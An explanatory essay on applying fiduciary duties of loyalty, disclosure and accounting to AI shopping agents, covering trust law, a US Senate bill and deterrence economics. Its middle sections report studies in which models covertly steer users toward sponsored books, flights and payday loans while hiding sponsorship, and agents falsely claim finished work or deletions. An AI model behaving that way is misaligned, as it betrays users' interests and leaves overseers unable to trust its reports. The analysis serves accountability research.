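# Enforcing fiduciary-style duties on AI agents whose conduct users cannot observe: trust-law remedies and AI audits

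## Fiduciary duties, hidden conduct and AI agents

A fiduciary is a person or firm that must by law act in the interest of someone else, called the beneficiary. Trustees, lawyers and company directors are fiduciaries, and so is anyone who agrees to buy, sell or negotiate for another person. Fiduciaries do most of their work out of the beneficiary's sight, so English and American courts developed duties and remedies over several centuries to address hidden conduct. The courts made fiduciaries open their books, hand over secret profits and, in some cases, prove that they had dealt fairly.

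The same problem now arises with AI agents, programs built on language models that shop, book travel or manage accounts for users. The user sees the result but little of what the agent did to reach it. Lawyers, computer scientists and at least one US senator have asked whether duties of this kind could bind the companies that offer these agents, and what it would take to enforce them.

### Trusts, human agents and their duties

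A trust gives one person control of property for the benefit of another. Suppose a father leaves a house and some shares to his sister, to hold for his two small children. The sister, as trustee, becomes the legal owner. She can sell the house, rent it out or move the money into bonds, and she looks like any other owner to a bank or a buyer. But she must do all of this for the children, who cannot watch her and are too young to judge her decisions.

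Agency is looser and far more common. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) starts from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of this law. The Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship that two people enter by consent, in which one, the agent, agrees to act for the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal is the beneficiary. Nobody has to transfer any property, and often nobody writes anything down. Because computer scientists use "agent" for software, it helps to call the agent in agency law a human agent.

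Trustees and human agents owe much the same duties. The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to do everything in that role for the beneficiary's benefit. Riedl and Desai describe a human agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, who finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has broken the duty even though the principal got the widgets at the expected price. A transaction is conflicted if the fiduciary, or someone tied to it, stands to gain from it separately from the beneficiary.

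The duty of care requires competence. A trustee who leaves the children's whole inheritance in one failing company may breach it even if the trustee gains nothing. The duty of disclosure requires the fiduciary to tell the beneficiary the facts that matter, above all any conflict of interest, because the beneficiary can consent to a conflict only if they know those facts. The duty to account requires the fiduciary to keep records and produce an itemised statement of what it received, spent and did, with supporting evidence. The beneficiary may challenge any item in the statement.

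Contract alone is not enough, partly because a principal cannot foresee every choice an agent will face. The law therefore reads some discretion into the agent's instructions. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a human agent must send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. UPS would charge $95 and the Postal Service $75. An agent who picks UPS has probably acted within the authority given, since the price is under the cap and recent trouble with the mail is a decent reason to pay more. An agent who spends $150 must cover the extra $50. Whether it is wrong to pay more than the lowest price depends on why the agent did so, and usually only the agent knows that.

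Economists call this the principal-agent problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on economics and law to identify three recurring difficulties: the agent has information the principal lacks, the agent has discretion, and the agent may serve someone else. A principal with only a contract would have to list in advance every temptation the agent might face, then prove each breach from records the agent holds. A general duty of loyalty makes the list unnecessary, and the duties to disclose and to account require the agent to give principals the information they need.

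### What an AI agent does and who shapes it

A language model by itself produces text, and an AI agent is a program that runs the model in a loop to carry out a task. The user states a goal, the model drafts a plan, and the program carries out the first step with an outside tool, such as a search engine or a shop's ordering interface. The program returns the result to the model as text, and the model picks the next step, until the task is done. Kolt contrasts a "copilot", which writes something when asked, with an "autopilot", which acts. OpenAI released its first such agent, Operator, in January 2025. It ordered groceries and reserved tables by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

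The user gives one instruction. Several companies have a hand in what happens next.

The developer trains the model on a large body of text, then uses example answers and ratings of the model's output to adjust it towards what most developers describe as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The user does not choose the resulting dispositions. The host is the company whose servers run the model, which may be the developer or a cloud firm. It controls which version runs on a given day and how much of each session it stores.

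The deployer offers the finished agent to the public and steers it mainly through the system prompt, standing instructions that the deployer adds to every conversation and that the user normally does not see. These instructions generally outrank the user's. Riedl and Desai point to the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. It ranked platform instructions first, then those of the business building a product on the model, then the user's. In one of its examples, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers the company's own instead. That is unremarkable in a shop's own chatbot, which everyone understands to represent the shop, but not in a shopping agent that is supposed to work for the buyer.

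An agent's tools can also influence its choices. A search service may rank some sellers higher or leave others out, and the text on a seller's page goes into the model along with the user's instructions. Language models sometimes fail to tell the two apart, a weakness that attackers exploit in what is called prompt injection. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects sellers to start tuning their pages to sway agents, and thinks the line between persuasion and improper interference will be hard to draw.

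People disagree about which of these companies should answer to the user. Here, "provider" means whichever one does, whether that is the developer, the deployer, or a single firm that is both.

### The $450 purchase

Riedl and Desai give an example that illustrates most of the problem. A user tells a shopping agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller.

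The user sees an order confirmation and a charge of $450, well under the limit, but not the $425 price. The user is $25 worse off and has no reason to investigate. By developers' usual standards, the agent did well because it followed the instruction and caused no apparent harm. A human agent who did the same, however, would have breached the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem and distinguish it from the "errant tool" problem, in which an agent makes a mistake, like the shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs.

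The agent could have paid $450 for reasons other than the deal with the seller. In a variation of theirs, the item is a phonograph, the two sellers' products are identical, and the agent prefers the more expensive seller because that seller has pledged to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches values the model picked up in training. No one makes a secret payment, but the user still pays for someone else's preference. Or the search tool may never have returned the $425 offer. Or the cheaper seller may have had a three-week delivery time, in which case the agent did its job. All of these produce the same confirmation and the same charge, and researchers have only begun to run experiments on what users notice. As in the courier example, neither a price under the cap nor a price above the cheapest offer shows whether the agent was loyal. That depends on why the agent chose as it did, and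 the evidence is in the system prompt, the tool results and the provider's contract with the seller.

### What the law gives the user now

Software cannot owe a duty to anyone. Agency under the Restatement requires two persons who both consent, and a program is not a person and does not consent. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Riedl and Desai also observe that, in practice, agency law keeps human agents in line through liability, which can mean damages or even prosecution, and neither threat deters a program.

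The provider, by contrast, is a legal person and could be a fiduciary, but it generally is not. It serves the user under an ordinary contract whose terms it wrote, and courts do not usually read fiduciary duties into such contracts. The exceptions depend on the provider's line of business. Under US securities law, an investment adviser that gives its advice through a program still owes its clients a fiduciary duty, but no such rule covers the provider of a shopping agent. Riedl and Desai conclude that the AI agent "seems to be allowed to gain benefits in secret", while a human agent is not, and they call the liability of the companies that train and deploy it unresolved.

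Providers are still subject to other laws. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) covers a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, where the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices and the states' tort law could already support civil claims over AI. A provider that advertised "always the best price" and steered buyers to a partner at $450 would be an obvious target for such a claim, though one that promised nothing would be harder to sue. The hearing was about AI agents that hack into other people's systems. Its chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, regards agents as products and has announced a bill to make companies liable for reckless design, an approach much better suited to a crashed hospital network than to a hidden $25.

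Banks also offer some protection, because they will often reverse a card payment when an agent has bought the wrong thing or paid an unacceptable price. Riedl and Desai find this somewhat reassuring, but the user in their example authorised anything under $500 and does not know there is anything to complain about.

### The AI AGENT Act

The most developed attempt to fill this gap in federal law is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer (AI AGENT) Act, a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) released a discussion draft for comment on 29 June 2026, and the senator introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and gives the bill's length as 25 pages, the same as the draft. Davis Wright Tremaine's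 analysis of S. 5051 describes the same main provisions that the draft contains, so the draft is a good guide to the bill, though some wording may have changed.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a draft bill, is primarily a competition measure. It would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or change settings there on the same terms as they could themselves. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Tech Policy Press compares such rules to the 1968 Carterfone decision, which made telephone monopolies accept other companies' equipment on their lines. The draft makes loyalty duties a condition of access, because people need to be able to trust an agent that can reach their email, shopping accounts and credit cards.

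This origin limits the bill's reach. The draft defines a custodial user agent as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform, so an agent that bought only from small shops would seem not to qualify. The bill also assumes that agents will access the platform separately from the user. Davis Wright Tremaine says it does not address agents that take over the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user.

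Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before their agents used that means of access. The FTC could let providers self-certify, and it or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could later remove a provider from the register if the provider or its agent breached the duties.

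Section 3(g) of the draft contains the duties. A custodial user agent:

- must reasonably safeguard the privacy and security of the user's data;
- must not handle the user's purchases, accounts or other online dealings in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- must not collect, use or share the user's data beyond what the service needs, and never for advertising, profiling or sale;
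- must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position;
- must keep real-time records of the actions it takes for the user and provide them on request, except for records the user has told it to delete;
- must not pass its authority to another company's agent or AI system without the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and any such delegate comes under the same duties.

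The draft includes duties of loyalty and care, and a thin version of the duty to account. It has no duty of disclosure, so it does not require a provider to tell the user about a commission. On consent, the draft is stricter than traditional law, which lets a trustee cure a conflict by revealing it and getting the beneficiary's agreement. Under the draft, no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive or limit the duties, so a line in the small print about "partner offers" would not help the provider.

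The word "fiduciary" appears in the senator's explanatory papers but not in the draft's provisions. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* refers to "fiduciary-like legal obligations", and the office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) refers to a duty of loyalty. The omission could matter in practice, because courts have much more reason to apply established fiduciary remedies when a statute calls someone a fiduciary than when it only lists duties.

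According to the section-by-section summary, an agent may earn money from affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, as long as it has not put its own interests above the consumer's. The deal with the seller in the $450 purchase would therefore not be a violation in itself, but taking the $450 offer over an identical one at $425 because of the deal very probably would be. The drafting is a little awkward because the text forbids conduct that benefits the *agent*, while the commission goes to the provider. The ban on departing from the user's reasonable expectations avoids this problem, since few people who set a $500 limit expect to pay $25 extra for an identical offer.

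The user would find this harder to discover, because the records clause covers "actions taken on the user's behalf". A log showing that the agent bought the item from a named seller for $450 at 3.12 p.m. would arguably satisfy the clause, even if it omitted the system prompt and the $425 offer that the agent saw and passed over. But the draft also directs the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or write technical standards for auditable records, and those could require more.

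The provider's own responsibility is also limited. Section 3(g) imposes its duties on the agent, which is software and cannot be made to pay for anything. The provider must take reasonable measures to keep its agents compliant, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts as the provider's own violation. One odd purchase might not establish a pattern, but a standing instruction to favour a partner easily would, because it runs in every user's session. Someone would have to see more than one user's receipts to notice the pattern.

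The FTC could recognise independent certification bodies that publish standards at least as strict as the section 3(g) duties and periodically check that agents meet them. It could not recognise a body that a single provider or platform owns, controls or mostly funds. Certification in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption, so the FTC would assume that the provider complies unless someone produced evidence against it. Trust law's best-known presumptions instead work against a fiduciary with a conflict of interest.

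The draft does not let the user sue. A user may complain to the FTC, which would enforce the Act as it enforces its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The omission appears deliberate, because the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) announced a second bill on the same day, on AI-generated sexual images, that does give victims a right to sue. State law would still apply where it did not conflict with the Act, so the user might have a claim under a state consumer statute. Otherwise, the user who lost $25 would have to rely on the FTC to take up the case and ask a court to order refunds, as it can when a company breaks one of its rules.

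The fines could be large, because the draft would have the FTC count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty under the FTC Act was $53,088 per violation in 2025. If a hidden preference for one seller cost 10,000 users $25 each, their losses would total $250,000 and the maximum fine would be about $531 million. Courts rarely impose fines near the maximum, and the money goes to the Treasury rather than to the users.

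According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also does not settle when an agent's purchase legally binds the user, or who among the user, seller, platform and provider bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of an instruction to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a booking costing far more than the user had in mind. S. 5051 was referred to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was still pending when the firm wrote, and there is no sign of a vote since. Both chambers are very unlikely to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If they don't, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

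## What users can detect when an AI agent favours someone else

A user who suspects nothing does not complain to the FTC, dispute a charge or ask for a log. Any remedy that a user must initiate therefore depends on what users notice, which researchers have tested in experiments.

A user can miss the agent's act, the alternatives it rejected, or the reason for its choice. An act is hidden when the user does not know what the agent did, such as how many shops it opened or whether it gave a seller the user's address. An alternative is hidden when the user never learns of an offer the agent passed over. A reason is hidden when the user sees the choice, and perhaps the other offers, but not why the agent made it. In the $450 purchase, the order confirmation shows the act, but the $425 offer is a hidden alternative and the provider's deal with the seller is a hidden reason.

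### A bookshop with secret sponsors

The most direct evidence on hidden reasons comes from a mock bookshop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books on display to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

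Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b), which searched the catalogue and showed books in a row that participants could swipe through. The researchers gave the models different instructions in different groups.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
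|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search page barely affected people's choices. Chat didn't make much difference either, except when the model was instructed to persuade.

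After the task, participants said whether the system had steered them and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. The low figures come mostly from these zero scores. When the model tried to persuade participants without being told to hide it, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had pushed (80.1%). When the model was told to hide its persuasion, 14.6% reported bias.

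The labels had little effect. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and the average detection score was still only 35.1% among people who had read a warning and seen the word "Sponsored" next to the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not treat the model's advice as biased. This is a problem for any rule that lets a provider cure a conflict of interest by disclosing it.

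Participants in this experiment could see the unsponsored books, but the models played them down by adding caveats or giving them only one or two unenthusiastic lines. These two practices had the strongest statistical association with a participant choosing a sponsored book. The models praised nearly all the sponsored books, which made the separate effect of praise hard to estimate.

Dissatisfaction did not alert people either. When offered a dollar in place of the book, similar shares of every group kept the book, between 30% and 39%. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups.

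The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the 61.2% shows what a provider could achieve if it tried, but is little evidence of what shopping agents do today. The books cost less than $10 and participants were not spending their own money, so people might well look harder at a $450 purchase. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, though a wary shopper would. But participants read the sales pitch and made the final choice themselves, so they had more information than a user who receives only an order confirmation.

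### Sponsored flights at twice the price

A provider may not need to order a model to persuade users. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines that paid the site a commission. A user who did not know which flights were available then asked for a recommendation. The model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

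Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64.1% of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poorer, a difference no user could discover from their own bookings.

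Wu and colleagues then told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Most became more favourable to the customer, though many still fell well short of putting the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became less favourable, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A system prompt that tells an agent to be loyal is therefore weak evidence that the agent was loyal.

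In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers, so a user who checked those facts would have found nothing wrong. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they withheld prices 21% of the time on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. These omissions hide how the flights compare and why the model mentioned the sponsored one. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models most protective of users in the first experiment, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

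*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and replicated the basic finding. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53.0%.

The exact rates are less certain because both teams used a language model to grade the replies. When Maier and colleagues ran three graders over the same 1,000 replies, the share counted as recommending the sponsored flight ranged from 47% to 71%, and the share counted as hiding the sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34% of all replies. Wu and colleagues' 65% is a share of a smaller set of replies, but it depends on the same kind of grading, so the precise number deserves little weight.

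In a further test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Maier and colleagues found that raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points. Raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. If other models behave the same way, a small kickback would distort an agent's advice about as much as a large one.

Maier and colleagues also tested a short request that users could add to their message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten models and from 53.0% to zero on the OpenAI pair. On GPT-4o, the request worked much better than a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer, which still left the rate at 26%.

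The title slightly overstates the table's effect. The request also told the model to choose on price, and a different request that did so without a table lowered the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. More importantly, the user's message already contained the full list of flights, whereas a shopping agent finds its own offers. Riedl and Desai describe a system prompt that limits the options an agent presents even when a lower price is available. A table would be little use in that case because the $425 offer might never appear in it. A user also has to suspect bias, or know about it in general, before making the request.

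A table seems unlikely to help a user in serious financial trouble. Wu and colleagues tested ten models on such a user, with a system prompt that promoted payday lenders where this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. In the replication, the ten models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. Maier and colleagues did not try the table request in this case, but they argue that it would not help because someone in distress is in no position to comparison-shop.

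### When the agent does the buying

In the book and flight experiments, a person could read the advice and ignore it. An agent that buys on its own removes that chance, and researchers have started to test such agents too. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), cited in *Ads for Agents* (2026), is about sponsorship bias that comes from the role a model is given.

Other work examines how sellers can influence agents. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a model made the final purchase. Its choices responded to price, ratings and reviews, but also to a product's position on the page and the platform's endorsement. Different models chose different products. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) summarises a similar project, ABxLab, in which varying prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts produced large and predictable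 shifts in agents' choices.

An agent can favour a seller for hidden reasons even when there is no deal with the provider and nothing suspicious in the system prompt. For example, it might pay $450 because that offer was listed first on the page. The seller or the marketplace gains, and the user sees the same confirmation either way.

Delegation may still give users some protection. *The Illusion of Choice* compares people with AI agents in an artificial decision task where the researchers planted false sources and told the system to reframe the evidence. The manipulation cut people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and the agents' by up to 28. A careful agent might therefore resist some sales pitches that would fool its user, although a 28-point drop is still large.

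An agent can also favour its own provider without being told to. *The Quiet Bundling* reports a test in which coding agents wrote programs that needed a language model and could choose the provider. Claude picked Anthropic's service more than 80% of the time, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, picked OpenAI's essentially every time. When the prompt described the rival's service as better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude still picked Anthropic's about as often. The programs might work well, and their owner would pay the agent's provider each time they ran. The models may have favoured their makers' services because they had seen more of their makers' documentation in training. The owner could not tell this from a commercial preference, because the finished program would look the same.

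These tests record what agents choose, and it is harder to say what their users would notice.

### How accurately agents report what they did

The obvious next step is to ask the agent. Its answer may be wrong, even about its own acts.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty invited researchers tried to break a group of AI agents with their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server. One researcher emailed a secret to an agent owned by someone else, then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for doing so. After more pressure, it reset the email program on its own machine, which cut off its access to the account, and claimed that the secret was gone. The owner then opened the mailbox on the email company's website and found the message still there.

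This is a single case, and the study did not estimate how often such cases occur. The false report came to light because the owner could check the mailbox independently. The user of a shopping agent usually has no independent way to check the session in which the agent searched for offers.

The best recent measurement of how often agents overclaim, or report more work than they did, is *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws, and to explain what the review had covered. Nothing was broken or missing, and the material was short enough for each model to take in. The researchers compared each agent's report with the record of the files it had opened, generously counting a file as opened if the agent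 had seen a single distinctive line from it.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, it explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. It admitted the gap in only about one in five. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6, and more capable models were no less likely to mislead when they had left work undone. The false claims also concealed missed defects. Agents that made them missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

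A shopping agent that reports comparing ten sellers after opening three pages would make the same kind of false claim. The claim would hide what the agent did, and therefore also the alternatives on the pages it never opened. Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other tasks, because they designed five demanding scenarios and simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, so a model that admits a gap receives less reward, but they did not test this.

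Agents also leave things out of their final reports that came up while they were working. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted a file that posed as an ordinary software component, so that an agent could run hostile code without meaning to. The code ran in 62 trials. The agents mentioned some risk while working in 46 of them, but they raised the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. In three of those 13, they denied that the code had run, including once when it had run 19 times. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had also falsely denied taking an action.

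Some false reports are probably honest mistakes, in that the agent's own evidence pointed to success. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers tampered with websites. Four of the six text-based agents declared nearly every run finished, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a shopping return, received a forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status. A user waiting for the refund would eventually notice, but might never notice a missed $425 offer.

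A more capable agent is not necessarily more candid about its failures. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 computer tasks. When the stronger agent reported a task as done, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker one. But the stronger agent failed 71 tasks without ever admitting failure, while the weaker one admitted failure 142 times.

Agents' reports on their own work can sometimes be very accurate. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translated advanced mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check. Their reports of success or failure matched the independent grading in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. The reports were probably this accurate because the task has a definite test of success. Shopping has a definite test of whether the order went through, but no equally clear test of whether the agent picked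 the best offer for the user.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that agents had misrepresented what they did in 10.3% of the failures that users reported after delegating work to them. This figure can include only the cases that users found out about. One user later discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

Most of these measurements concern acts, because researchers can check an act against a record. They reveal much less about whether an agent would answer truthfully if asked which offers it rejected, or why. It is also difficult to establish whether a model's written reasoning shows its real reasons. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can mislead even when the task succeeded, for instance by misdescribing what the agent observed. A report on the $450 purchase could easily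 mislead too. If the agent tells the user only that it found the item within budget and placed the order, the report is true but omits the $425 offer.

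## Detection odds, profit-stripping and the economics of shifting a burden

If users seldom notice that an agent has favoured someone else, its provider can expect most disloyal purchases to go unchallenged. If a court takes back only the provider's gain in the few cases it sees, the provider keeps the gain from all the others. Economists have a simple way to calculate how much more than the gain a remedy must take to deter disloyalty, and the same method shows how far shifting the burden of proof can help.

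### When a hidden breach pays

Suppose a provider gains an amount g from a breach. With probability p, a court or regulator later holds it liable and makes it pay a sanction S, which includes handing back the gain. On average the breach is worth g − pS to the provider, so it pays to be disloyal unless

S ≥ g/p.

Under profit-stripping, the provider must hand over its gain and nothing more, so S equals g. The average value of the breach is then (1 − p)g, which is positive whenever p is below 1. If courts catch one breach in ten, the provider keeps, on average, 90% of its gains from disloyalty. Even when it loses a case, it is no worse off than if it had been loyal. In practice, legal costs, interest and bad publicity raise S somewhat, and the formula assumes a provider that cares only about money and can estimate its odds.

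Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds early versions of this reasoning in the eighteenth-century reformer Cesare Beccaria and, more explicitly, in Jeremy Bentham. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, established it in modern economics by treating the chance of catching and convicting offenders and the size of the punishment as things a society chooses together. Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman applied this kind of analysis to fiduciaries in their 1991 article "The Fiduciary Relationship", which Sitkoff (2024) cites in a chapter on the economics of fiduciary law. They argued that the law readily infers disloyalty from appearances because disloyalty is hard to prove.

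The standard formula uses harm instead of gain. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, put the best fine at h/p, where h is the harm done. Someone facing that fine will go ahead only if the act is worth more to them than the harm it does to others. This makes sense for useful activities that sometimes hurt people, such as driving or running a factory. A secret commission has no such use. It moves money from the user to the provider and the seller, so there is no reason to allow it even when the gain exceeds the harm, and g/p is the smallest fine that removes the temptation. In the $450 purchase, where the user lost $25, h/p is only a quarter larger than g/p if the seller paid the provider a $20 commission.

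### Suspicion and proof

The probability p equals q × r, where q is the probability that someone suspects the breach and brings a claim, and r is the probability that the claim, once brought, succeeds.

Suppose that q is 0.05 for the $20 commission, so one disloyal purchase in twenty leads to a claim. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. A q of 0.05 may well be too high, because few participants in the bookshop experiment reported concealed persuasion even when the researchers asked them directly, and bringing a claim over $25 is much harder than filling in a survey.

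Under ordinary rules, the user must prove why the agent chose the more expensive offer, mostly from records that the provider holds. If such claims succeed one time in five, p is 0.01 and the sanction has to be $2,000, a hundred times the commission. The law could shift the burden, so that once the user shows that the provider had a deal with the seller, the provider must prove that the choice was loyal. If that raises the success rate, r, to 0.9, the required sanction falls to about $444.

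| Chance of a claim (q) | Chance it succeeds (r) | Required sanction for a $20 commission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | $2,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | $444 |
| 0.05 | 1 | $400 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | $400 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | $89 |

That is a large improvement, but even if every claim succeeded, the sanction would still have to be g/q, or $400, because 19 out of 20 disloyal purchases would produce no claim. Making detection five times as likely would achieve the same thing without changing the burden of proof. Burden shifting might raise q a little, because people bring more claims when they expect to win, but a user who thinks the purchase went well will not sue under any rule.

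The table treats each purchase separately, which may be too pessimistic when one standing instruction affects every user. If a single class action or regulator's order could strip the commission from all the affected purchases, q would be the chance that anybody noticed. With 10,000 users that chance could be far above 5%, but much lower than the number of users suggests, because they all receive the same uninformative confirmation.

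Lawmakers could instead raise S rather than p. US antitrust law, for example, trebles damages, but tripling the sum taken is enough only if p is at least one third, and tripling $20 gives $60, far short of $444. The FTC's maximum penalty per violation would be enough even if p were very small, but only if a court imposed it.

Craswell thinks that multiplying penalties by 1/p is "almost never necessary". His example is a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could alter its operations to limit the damage to $5 million, which would save society $10,000 on average. If the firm expects to escape liability three times out of four, the alteration saves it only $2,500, and fourfold damages would restore the full $10,000 incentive. That calculation assumes that the firm's chance of being held liable stays at 25% even if it makes the alteration, but courts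 usually punish milder offences less often. If the alteration also reduced that chance to 10%, the firm's expected bill would drop from $15,000 to $5,000. It would save the full $10,000, so ordinary damages would be enough.

Craswell's objection has less force against a hidden commission. The toxic-leak firm cannot avoid all liability, so it responds to every change in the penalty, whereas a provider can comply completely by not favouring its partner. If compliance guarantees that a defendant pays nothing, Craswell accepts that any sanction above the minimum works and that even an enormous one does no harm. Large sanctions become excessive when loyal providers also risk paying them.

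Mistakes of that kind have a second cost, which is less obvious. They weaken deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell show, because a provider compares what it expects to pay if disloyal with what it expects to pay if loyal. Let c be the chance that a claim against a loyal provider succeeds, and suppose that loyal and disloyal providers attract equally many claims. The condition becomes

S ≥ g / (q(r − c)).

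Shifting the burden helps deter disloyalty by raising r, but it also raises c. The deterrence it adds therefore depends on how often a loyal provider can prove its loyalty.

### What a failure to explain proves

Suppose that providers had a deal with the chosen seller in 1,000 purchases, and that the agent was disloyal in 100 of them. For every purchase, a court asks the provider to show that the choice was loyal. The provider can never show this if the agent was disloyal, and usually can if the agent was loyal. But even a provider whose agent was loyal fails with probability f, perhaps because the host did not store the session or has since retired that version of the model. These figures, too, are only illustrative.

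If f is 0.05, then 45 of the 900 loyal choices go unexplained, along with all 100 disloyal ones, so the probability that an unexplained choice was disloyal is 100/145, or 0.69. If f is 0.5, then 450 loyal choices go unexplained and the probability falls to 100/550, or 0.18. Civil courts generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not, and the lack of an explanation meets that standard here on its own only if f is below about 0.11.

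The deterrence formula gives a similar result. Disloyal providers always lose these cases, so r is 1, and loyal ones lose them with probability f. With the $20 commission and q at 0.05, the required sanction is $421 when f is 0.05 and $800 when f is 0.5. When f is 0.8, it rises to $2,000, the same as under the ordinary burden of proof if courts applying that burden never held a loyal provider liable. Reversing the burden would then achieve nothing except punishing many loyal providers.

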